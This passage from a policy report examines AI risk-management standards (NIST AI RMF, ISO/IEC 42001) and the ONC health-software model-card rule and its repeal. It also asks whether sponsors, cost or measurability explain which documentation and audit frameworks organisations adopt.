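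If developers had properly fixed half of the 154 problems without saying so, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The public record does not rule out either figure. A developer's announcement also does not prove that a fix works unless someone outside the company retests the model.

Casper signed the evaluators' letter and helped write the January paper on audits, so he advocates stronger outside scrutiny as well as studying it. But the study's criteria are explicit, and a company that thinks it has been miscounted could publish what it did. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. The accord's board committees are supposed to make sure companies fix what auditors find, but without a duty to publish,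 a future study of those audits would also lack public information.

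## Risk-management standards: the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The auditors in the White House accord will check whether a company's controls work as intended. Management standards similarly cover how any organisation that builds or uses AI handles risk, rather than how a given model behaves. Two of the best known are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is free and offers no certification, and ISO/IEC 42001, against which outside auditors can certify an organisation.

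### NIST's four functions

A 2020 act of Congress directed NIST to write its framework, and the agency published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its rules for AI risk, decides who is responsible and trains its staff.
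- Map: staff work out what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. By the end, they should know enough to decide whether to build or use it at all.
- Measure: they test the system for those risks and keep monitoring it in use.
- Manage: they decide which risks to deal with first and how, and whether the system should go ahead.

The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that these are not a checklist and that an organisation may select the ones that suit it. A company that has achieved five of the 72 can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework, which makes it easy to endorse but makes compliance almost impossible to measure.

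The framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, argues that for these reasons the framework can't replace binding rules. It still credits NIST with giving people a common language for discussing risk.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, procedures and people through which an organisation controls its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes a cycle in which the organisation plans its controls, applies them, checks them and corrects what isn't working. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect people. A certificate typically lasts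 three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit every year.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a documented process that an auditor has examined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this doesn't show any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. For this reason, *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to the auditor's findings.

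In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Several large companies already had certificates by then.

### One lending model under both

Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of white applicants for a loan and 45% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher, as in New York's bias audits, gives a ratio of 0.75. This table shows where each document deals with this disparity, though the ISO clauses are only the closest matches.

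| What the bank does | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes senior executives responsible for the risk | Govern 2.3 | Clause 5 (leadership) |
| Records the software's purpose, users and relevant laws | Map 1.1 | Clause 4 (context) |
| Decides how large a gap it will tolerate | Map 1.5 | Clause 6 (planning) |
| Estimates how likely and how serious the harm is | Map 5.1 | Clause 6 (planning) |
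| Compares approval rates and records the result | Measure 2.11 | Clause 9 (performance evaluation) |
| Decides whether to keep, fix or switch off the software | Manage 1.1 and 2.4 | Clause 10 (improvement) |

Neither document sets a maximum gap. The bank has to act on this result if its policy is to investigate any ratio below 0.8, but not if the limit is 0.7, although it may still be breaking lending law. An ISO auditor would look for evidence that staff made the comparison, that managers saw it and that someone followed up. A bank that did all of this could keep its certificate even if the software still favoured white applicants.

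NIST's document is more helpful on causes, because it separates systemic, statistical and human bias. The bank's software might have learned from decades of discriminatory lending, or from data that included too few Black borrowers. Loan officers might also trust its scores too readily. NIST cautions that balancing results between groups doesn't necessarily make a system fair, since the system may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

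### A legal defence for following a standard

Some American states give companies a reason to adopt these standards by offering an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts even if it broke the law. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered one to companies that complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's. The defence could be valuable because penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, according to the vendor Glacis. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has a similar provision.

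To use the defence in Colorado, a company had to discover the violation itself, for instance through testing or an internal review, and correct it, as well as have the paperwork. The bank in the example could not have relied on the defence if it had measured the gap and then ignored it. The defence therefore gave companies a reason to fix problems as well as comply, at least if they expected someone to sue.

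Both states' laws refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance, which the federal government can change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The revision, still under way in 2026, would affect the framework's category on workforce diversity. The instruction doesn't mention fairness or bias in general, so the test in the lending example may remain.

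iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, where "EN" marks a European standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't let a company presume that it meets the EU law in question. Its legal advantage in Europe is therefore smaller than the "EN" label may suggest.

Banks may also have less need for a separate AI framework. In a late 2026 guide, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and asks banks to manage it within their existing systems (OCC, 2026). A bank could satisfy its examiners this way without announcing that it had adopted NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

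### Certificates and customers

Procurement requirements give companies another reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that suppliers can use a certificate to meet them, which NIST's framework can't offer in the same form. AI CERTs, a training company that profits from interest in certification, reports that cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance. It is unclear how many government or corporate contracts require a certificate.

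Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the first major cloud provider to announce ISO/IEC 42001 certification, in November 2024. AWS reports that the certificate covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It may not cover other AWS AI services, so customers who use them would need to check. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. AI CERTs also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic as certificate holders.

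These companies are influential, but they don't show that the standard is common. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the 16 standards it covers. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable, calls the evidence of adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

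The older security standard may help the new one spread, since both follow the same general structure. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British supply-chain company, TVS SCS UK, prepared to manage an AI assistant for its staff. It first compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the management systems it already had, then adapted its existing processes for data, security and risk. A company without such systems would have to build much more from scratch.

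### Surveys of commitment and practice

Surveys show a wide gap between what organisations have announced and what they do, although the available figures don't directly measure use of NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) cites a study of large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or "thought leadership", but only 9% documented their data and models and 2% kept a log of incidents. The paper doesn't name a funder for the study. The 76% is a generous measure because a company could qualify by publishing articles about AI ethics.

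ISACA, a professional association that sells credentials in AI auditing, security and risk, ran a more recent poll. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers people who work in fields such as security and auditing. Thirty-eight percent reported that their organisation had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026).

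Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly. A policy is therefore about three times as common as a tested way to switch the system off, which NIST's framework also recommends. More than half (56%) didn't know how long it would take to stop an AI system after a security incident. ISACA has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, and respondents may not know everything their employers do.

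### Simulated staff at a lender

Simons and Broniatowski tested NIST's framework at a simulated lender, where GPT-5.5 played a system owner, a middle manager, a line executive and an enterprise executive. The lender used either a conventional model that scores loan applications or a language-model "copilot" that helps human underwriters.

Simons and Broniatowski gave each role three problems: a weakly justified refusal, an apparent lending gap that affected a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the software. They ran each of the 24 combinations of role, software and problem five times, for 120 responses.

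All 120 responses received full marks for turning the framework into work suited to the role and for identifying who was responsible for what. Far fewer received full marks for governance value, which depended on whether the work was useful to other levels of the company and reached someone with the power to act.

| Simulated role | Full credit for governance value |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
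| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The system owner and middle manager often designed sensible checks but seldom connected them to a decision in their responses. In a real bank, the people closest to the software may be the first to notice a lending gap but lack the authority to stop using the software.

Responses with governance value often did not show how anyone would reduce the risk. Of the 57 that received full credit for governance value, only 22 also received it for risk reduction. For the lending gap, 8 of 20 responses about the scoring model reached that level, compared with 4 of 20 about the copilot. None of the 20 responses about overreliance on the copilot did. A bank can adjust a scoring model's cut-off, but a copilot's influence on an underwriter's judgement is harder to detect and correct.

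Simulated staff are weak evidence about real firms. Running the same prompt five times shows how consistently GPT-5.5 answers it, but not how much banks differ. Nobody had validated the scoring rubric, and it partly builds in the difference between roles, because full credit required a strong connection to authority and executives have more authority by definition.

Simons and Broniatowski argue that real employees might do worse, since the simulated ones knew unusually well who could make each decision. But a real manager can keep pressing a reluctant boss or bring in the legal department, which a single written response can't capture. An institute backed by NIST and the National Science Foundation supported the study. Simons and Broniatowski propose repeating the test with human subjects or real teams, and advise NIST to link each activity in its framework to a decision and to someone who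 can make it.

### AIUC-1 and testing the product itself

Companies that buy AI agents, which can act on their own, may want to know how the agents behave as well as how their suppliers manage risk. AIUC-1 is a certification for such agents from AIUC, a start-up that also offers insurance against their failures. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC now offer it together with SOC 2, an established examination in which an accounting firm reports on a supplier's controls over security and related matters.

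Desai, whose firm sells assurance services, reports that the joint offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agents, so it combines an examination of the organisation with an evaluation of its product. Frequent testing matters because a supplier can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. If it did so the day after a test, customers would wait about three months for the next one. Surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001 are about a year apart.

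Many corporate buyers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so AIUC-1 can spread through an existing purchasing habit. Its uptake so far is unclear. Desai also warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers will leave gaps in the market.

NIST has also begun to address testing more directly. In August 2026 it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. The comment period closed on 6 October. The bank in the lending example could use this method to test whether its copilot leads underwriters to treat similar applicants differently.

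## The case that sponsors and legal force decide uptake

NIST can recommend its risk framework but can't make a company use it. On one explanation of why some frameworks spread and others fade, that kind of power is what matters most. The argument has three premises:

- Organisations respond to bodies that can reward or punish them.
- Frameworks backed by such bodies came into use.
- Frameworks without such backing did not.

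If sponsors and legal force decide uptake, a framework's quality matters less than who backs it. Someone with a better audit method should then spend less time refining it and more time persuading a regulator to require it.

### Who makes the argument

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. In a proposal in the Federal Register (2025), ONC wrote that hospitals and doctors had widely adopted a feature for recording patients' family medical history "due to participation in those programs", meaning programs under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, that call for certified software.

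Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opposed that proposal but shares the premise. In a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), he accepts that certification is voluntary but argues that it marks a product as trustworthy, which leads more buyers to adopt it. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified software. Another opponent's blog post, docnotes' *Deregulating Health IT Safety* (2026), compares the requirements to the seatbelt rule for cars: "The requirement is what made them so."

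Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho came close to this view in 2022, when they argued that AI audits depend on the institutions around them. But their claim is mainly about whether audits have an effect, and a framework can spread widely without having any effect.

### Four kinds of sponsor

"Sponsor" covers bodies with very different powers.

| Sponsor | Example | Its hold over adopters | How it can withdraw |
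|---|---|---|---|
| An author employed by the adopter | Anthropic staff who wrote the company's safety policy | Influence over colleagues and managers | The company rewrites the policy |
| A platform that sets defaults | Hugging Face, which displays a card on each model's front page | Control of what users see | The platform changes its website |
| An agency that sets terms for others | Canada's Treasury Board, whose directive binds federal departments | Control of approval, money or access | The agency amends its rules, often after consultation |
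| A legislature | California's, which passed SB 53 | Fines and lawsuits | Legislators pass another law |

A researcher who works for a company may get a framework adopted quickly, but only by that company. FactSheets was written by IBM researchers and had IBM's backing, yet there is little sign that other suppliers adopted the format. A platform that hosts models reaches far more people, but it will hesitate to demand much of users who could upload their models elsewhere. Agencies and legislatures can demand more. A law is usually harder to undo than an agency's rule, which officials appointed by a new president can withdraw.

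### A model card for hospital software

ONC, a sponsor of the third kind, has both imposed a framework and withdrawn it. In January 2024 it finalised a rule that brought the model card into hospitals. The rule covered tools that make predictions about patients, such as their risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of readmission soon after discharge.

From the start of 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each such tool, which ONC called "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, describes what they covered:

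- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its purpose and the patients it is meant for;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. As Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, the disclosure duty applied when a tool was part of certified software. A company that sold a sepsis predictor outside certified software did not have to write a card.

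ONC's power over developers was indirect. Medicare's programmes require participating hospitals to use certified software, so hospitals buy it and developers seek certification. According to docnotes, the Justice Department has pursued developers that falsely claimed to meet ONC's standards, so lying to get certified is risky.

By the time of the 2025 proposal, 183 developers had certified 232 products under the rule, which is fast uptake for a framework less than two years old. But certification shows only that a product can display the information, not that the cards were any good or that anyone read them. Some of these products may have included no predictive tool to describe.

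In the same programme, ONC counted 340 products certified to record, calculate or report measures of care quality, but only 71 certified for an optional feature that filters the results. Developers seem to do less when certification is optional, but demand may also have been low, since ONC had heard that hospitals had other ways to filter their results.

### Why ONC wanted to remove it

The 2024 rule cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both on his first day in office. In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards, partly to comply with Trump's order on AI. It acknowledged, however, that it had first proposed the cards more than six months before Biden's AI order. ONC also gave four practical reasons for dropping them, and Bonta answered each one.

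| ONC's reason | Bonta's reply |
|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone has opened one | Hospitals say they need this information, so ONC should improve the cards |
| The expected benefits, including up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction, have not appeared | Providers' support for transparency is reason enough not to abandon it |
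| Other technology companies sell similar tools without the same duties | ONC shouldn't lower its standard to match the least regulated companies |
| The duties are a burden and hold back innovation | Trustworthy tools spread more easily, and hospitals will now have to do more of the checking |

ONC's evidence on the first point was thin. For the claim about clinicians, it cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the developers. Hospitals had had the cards for less than four months at that point. ONC itself had less than a year of experience when it concluded that the benefits weren't arriving, and hospitals that already had their software may not have made any purchases in that time that a card could have informed.

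Bonta's evidence shows that hospitals lacked information about AI tools, but not that they used it once they had it. He reports that hospitals told his office they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that vendors kept important details secret. But his inquiry began in August 2022, well before the cards existed, so these complaints can't show whether hospitals used them. He also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but they could say so without ever reading a card. A count of how often hospital staff opened the cards would have been much more useful, and neither side cited one.

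### The estimated saving

ONC estimated that removing the duties would save between 211 and 1,812 hours of work per product each year. It reached the range in three steps:

1. It took the original cost of meeting the whole rule on decision support, 2,200 to 4,600 hours, and assumed that yearly maintenance takes 12% of that, or 264 to 552 hours.
2. It assumed that removing the model cards and risk management would cut maintenance by 80%, which saves 211 to 442 hours.
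3. It added the time that developers spend updating the cards and their risk management, which is between 0 and 1,370 hours.

Across 232 products, the saving is 48,952 to 420,384 hours a year, worth $6.8 million to $58.4 million at $139 an hour. The high estimate is equivalent to most of a full-time employee's year for each product. The range is wide mainly because the updating work depends on how many predictive tools a developer supplies, and at the low end a developer spends no time on updates.

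ONC based these figures on its assumptions about effort, not on developers' time records, and they leave out any extra work for hospitals. Federal anti-discrimination law requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age. Bonta argues that this will be much harder without the cards.

### How hospitals and developers responded

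docnotes analysed 298 public comments with the help of AI. It found 151 against the proposal, 91 in favour and 56 mixed or neutral. Support came mainly from software companies, while health systems, clinicians, professional associations and patient-safety groups were prominent among the critics. These counts cover the whole proposal, which went far beyond model cards, and nearly a quarter of the comments came from organised campaigns. On the cards alone, Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments opposed removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were never clinicians at the bedside but the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety.

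In the April letter, the EHR Association, which represents the developers, had already called it "simply unacceptable" to impose strict duties on certified products but not on the many other technology companies in the field. When ONC issued its final rule, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the adoption of "a number of recommendations" from its members and others but did not mention model cards.

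ONC released that rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC had retreated from much of its original plan. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final version cuts 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still removes the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists both the disclosure duty and the risk-management duty among the removals. The $1.55 billion in the title is the long-run saving from the entire rule.

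Most changes in ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), take effect 60 days after publication. According to Nonalgorithmic, the model card change takes effect on 28 December, so in early December developers are still formally required to give hospitals the information.

The repeal is a good test of the argument. If developers wrote cards only because ONC required them, the cards should disappear or go out of date during 2027. ONC expects some other features to survive without a requirement, such as the list of a patient's implanted devices, which would cost developers money to remove and annoy their customers. Model cards are easier to lose because they go out of date if developers stop updating them.

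Hospitals could keep the cards in use by requiring them in contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They would then take over as sponsors. A large hospital group might be able to do this, but a small rural hospital may have little bargaining power over the company that runs all its records.

### Laws that few people obey

Local Law 144 is an obvious problem for the second premise. New York's City Council required bias audits and set daily fines, yet researchers found few published audits.

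A defender can reply that the first premise is about reward and punishment, and the city rarely checked. Suppose the fine for skipping an audit is $100,000 and the chance of getting caught is 1%. The expected cost of skipping it is $1,000, probably less than the price of the audit. Medicare's officials, by contrast, closely examined a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. Within three months they had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes.

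This reply can easily become circular, because it can't be wrong if a sponsor counts as powerful only when people obey it. To avoid this, we can judge a sponsor's power before looking at uptake. One test is whether the sponsor checks adopters before they get something they need. ONC did, because a product had to be certified before hospitals could use it to meet Medicare's terms. New York lets an employer start using a tool and then waits for someone to complain. By this test, the argument correctly predicts more uptake for ONC's rule, but these are only two cases, and New York's low count includes employers that the law may not cover.

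### Practices that spread without a law

Hugging Face's default model card reached tens of thousands of models though no law required it, and red-teaming was spreading among AI developers before governments asked for it. Even in health care, the Coalition for Health AI has put its own model cards into use in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, according to the California Department of Justice.

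A platform sponsored the Hugging Face example and an industry coalition sponsored the health one, so they count against the argument only if it is limited to law. Red-teaming is harder to explain this way, since no single body promoted it. But it spread as a loose practice, and none of the published guides to it became standard. Unlike a general idea, which companies can copy from each other, a particular template needs someone to maintain it and give people a reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

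Widening the definition creates a problem, however, because nearly every framework has the backing of some university, company or ministry, including many that were little used. The Dutch human rights assessment had a ministry's backing, yet its evaluation drew on only a few completed examples. Having a sponsor is therefore not enough to secure uptake. The third premise, that frameworks without a sponsor fail, is difficult to check because a template that nobody promoted or used often leaves no trace.

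### Laws that copy existing practice

If legislators require a practice after most companies have adopted it, the law and the practice will be correlated even though the practice caused the law. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers already published safety frameworks.

A before-and-after count can't show how much uptake a law caused. In an invented example, seven of ten companies publish a safety policy before a law requires one, and nine do afterwards. If one of the two newcomers would have published anyway, and three of the original seven would have stopped without the law, then only five would be publishing without it (7 + 1 − 3). The law's effect would be four companies, not two. If both newcomers would have published anyway and none of the seven would have stopped, the effect would be zero.

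The best defense of the argument is that a law can sustain a practice it didn't start. Companies have loosened their voluntary safety policies when competition increased, and a legal duty makes it harder to drop a policy altogether. Some companies may also have adopted the practice because they expected a law, which would make the law partly responsible for adoption before it passed. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because any early adopter can be counted as evidence of the law's influence.

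The health-software rule is clearer evidence that a law can precede the practice it requires. ONC borrowed the model card from AI researchers, but such disclosure seems to have been uncommon among hospital software vendors. Hospitals told Bonta's office that vendors kept this information "behind proprietary walls", although his letter doesn't date their answers. Developers' complaints about the burden also suggest that disclosure was uncommon, since a company that already kept and shared these records would have had less to complain about. Neither ONC's proposal nor Bonta's letter gives the number of companies outside ONC's programme that published similar cards voluntarily.

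The developers also influenced the sponsor. Their association asked for relief in an April 2025 letter, which ONC quoted in its proposal that December. The change of president made ONC more willing to listen, so the developers didn't bring about the repeal alone. Still, adopters who can help remove a rule are not simply responding to a sponsor's power, and some rules may survive partly because adopters don't object to them.

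### What remains of the argument

A narrower version of the claim holds up fairly well. A sponsor that controls something adopters need, and checks them before providing it, can make a framework common within a year or two and keep it common for as long as it wants. This explains why adopters produce the documents, but it explains much less about whether the documents change anyone's decisions. ONC could point to no public evidence that its model cards had changed any.

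This account also doesn't explain why a sponsor keeps one framework and abandons another. ONC had proposed removing its rules on usability testing and quality management along with the model cards, but Pennic reports that ONC kept the baseline requirements for both testing and quality management. Cost alone doesn't obviously explain the choice, because ONC had estimated that ending the usability tests would save $22 million to $33 million a year, well within its range for the model cards. ONC was the sponsor in each case, so the difference must lie in the frameworks themselves or in who wanted them removed.

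## The case that cost and measurability decide uptake

ONC kept its rules on usability testing but dropped its model cards, so a sponsor's power can't fully explain which frameworks were adopted. Two features of the frameworks might also matter. One claim is that frameworks spread if they take little work, because organisations skip work they can avoid. The other is that frameworks spread if they produce a number, which a company can put in a chart and a customer can write into a contract.

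Low cost and measurability often go together, since software can calculate many figures for almost nothing. But an expensive audit may produce a single ratio, and a paragraph on how people might misuse a model takes little time to write and contains no figures.

### What a framework costs

An audit or evaluation often places larger burdens on an organisation than the fee. It takes staff time, may reveal secrets, may create evidence for someone who sues the organisation, and may delay the release or use of a system.

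| Cost | Model card | New York bias audit | Outside evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | About 40 minutes for a model that is already public | Gathering applicants' records | Helping the evaluators, for weeks or months |
| Fee | None | From about $1,500 to five figures, every year | No public price |
| Secrets | Training data and methods | Vendors' data | Unreleased models and internal documents |
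| Legal exposure | Admitting a known fault | Publishing a low impact ratio | A written list of dangerous weaknesses |
| Delay | Slight | 10 business days' notice before using the tool | Testing time before release |

The 40-minute figure comes from Liang and colleagues, who wrote 42 model cards for their experiment on downloads, using what was already known about each model. A developer who first had to test the model on different groups of people would need much longer.

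The prices for bias audits come from companies that sell them. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts an independent audit of one tool at $1,500 to $2,000 and complex work by large firms in the low-to-mid five figures. Langley's company, Bias Audit USA, charges $1,950, and another vendor, SOMA, lists an audit at $9,000. Most firms publish no price, so these figures may not be typical.

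Lawyers at the firm Seyfarth Shaw were more worried about the other burdens. Courtney Stieber told CFO (2023), a trade publication, that employers deliberately avoid collecting the data on applicants' race and sex that the audit requires. Her colleague Robert Szyba thought the notice period could be hard on large employers, such as hospitals, that must process many candidates quickly. Both spoke before enforcement began, so these were predictions.

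Evaluators of frontier models don't seem to publish prices. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most limited audit to take at least a few weeks, so it probably costs far more than a basic bias audit. Checking a developer's paperwork is much cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. But the scores only measure how complete the documents are, not whether they are true.

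In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, published in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more managers named gaps in knowledge (59%) than budgets (48%) as an obstacle to responsible AI, and 41% named uncertainty about regulation. The knowledge and budget obstacles overlap, though, since a company can pay for training or hire people who already have the knowledge.

### Making a model card easier to write

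*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) presents DocML, a tool meant to make model cards less tedious to write. DocML is an extension for JupyterLab, a notebook program in which many data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section and links to good examples. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

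The researchers recruited 16 people who had used notebooks and shared models before, and gave DocML to eight of them at random. Everyone first learned about model cards. Each participant received a notebook with a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The first was to choose between two models and complete the card for their choice, and the second was to build a new model and update the card.

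Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This is suggestive, but the groups are small. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

DocML also helped people keep the notebook and the card consistent with each other, but it didn't make them better at finding mistakes. The researchers had put three errors in each card, or 24 per group. DocML users corrected nine and the others corrected ten.

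The study therefore gives some support to a modest version of the cost claim, in which a well-timed reminder affects which topics people cover. It can't show that such a tool would make model cards more common. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that they had just reminded both groups that model cards exist, and busy engineers get no such reminder.

### Which sections developers complete

Comparing two frameworks is difficult because they usually have different sponsors. Comparing the sections of one template on one website is a better test because the sponsor is the same.

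Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially.

The measurability claim predicts this, since metrics and computing power are figures, but so does the cost claim. By the end of training, a developer already knows the model's architecture and what hardware it ran on, while interpretability may require a separate research project. Describing risks also takes a lot of work. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, reports that respondents in Hugging Face's own study found the section on risks the longest and hardest to complete.

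The 100 cards were also much fuller than most. Chakraborti and colleagues checked 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed". Only 15.9% of the models came with any evaluation, 2.2% with a description of risks and 0.7% with an estimate of carbon emissions, and about 0.1% had all three.

Cards have become more common. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the site in December 2025, of which 753,881 had no card. About two thirds had one, compared with 43% in the 2022 study of 32,111 cards, though software may have generated many of the new ones.

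Ethics is one of two kinds of information that help to separate the claim about cost from the claim about measurability. In a sample of 132 model cards and similar documents, Bhat and colleagues found that 35% discussed bias or ethics but fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support the discussion. If numbers mattered most, measurements should have been more common. Instead, more of the documents included a few sentences of prose, which take less work to produce.

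The second is carbon emissions, which are a number and fairly easy to estimate:

emissions = power × hours × carbon intensity of the electricity

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 chips that each draw 0.5 kilowatts for 200 hours, using 10,000 kilowatt-hours in total. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the training emits 4 tonnes, and at 0.05 kilograms it emits half a tonne. The developer needs to know where the data centre is to choose the right figure, and some cloud providers won't say. A developer who knows the hardware and the hours could still publish a range, but very few do.

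### Measurements that developers stopped publishing

Large developers used to report more about emissions. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models. On each of seven topics, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. These averages combine the paper's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models.

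| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | First nine months of 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest, although it had been one of the easier topics to measure. The mix of developers changed between the two periods, which could explain part of the fall. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, published detailed bias evaluations with its early Llama models but only vaguely mentioned such evaluations with its most recent release.

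The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps product adoption, affects business metrics or is required by regulation. A third thought companies concentrated on toxic content because their models of corporate risk already included it.

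Neither cost nor measurability explains this well on its own. The method for calculating emissions didn't become harder or more expensive between 2022 and 2025, but how much a company expected to gain or lose by publishing the figures seems to have changed. Embarrassment could count as a cost, but then the claim that cost decides uptake would no longer be about cost in the ordinary sense.

Privacy and labour conditions fit the measurability claim better. Reuel and colleagues think developers rarely report on them partly because no reliable methods exist for measuring them, and one interviewee described designing new methods as "incredibly time consuming".

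### Whether users reward good documentation

The 2022 experiment on downloads left open whether better cards attract users. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked for a link between card depth and popularity among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They measured depth by counting each card's words related to safety and governance. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in depth.

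The count is crude because it includes cards that warn of "harmful bias" only in passing, which tells the reader very little. All 500 models were already very popular, so the result doesn't show whether documentation helps an obscure model become known. But the result gives developers little reason to expect more downloads from a better card.

A card's depth depended much more on who made the model. Cards from the same developer resembled each other, and those from Meta and Google used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Measurability can't explain this difference, because emissions and bias are no harder to measure for one company than for another. Cost might explain some of it, because a company that has written one thorough card can reuse much of it for the next model. But the company still has to decide to write the first one. Chae and colleagues attribute the similarities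 among a developer's cards to its own conventions and internal rules.

### Which benchmarks developers report

Stanford HAI compared the benchmark results that developers published for seven models that were leading at the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison has two tables, one with nine tests of general capability, such as mathematics and programming, and one with nine tests of safety and responsible AI, including BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SimpleQA, which tests factual accuracy.

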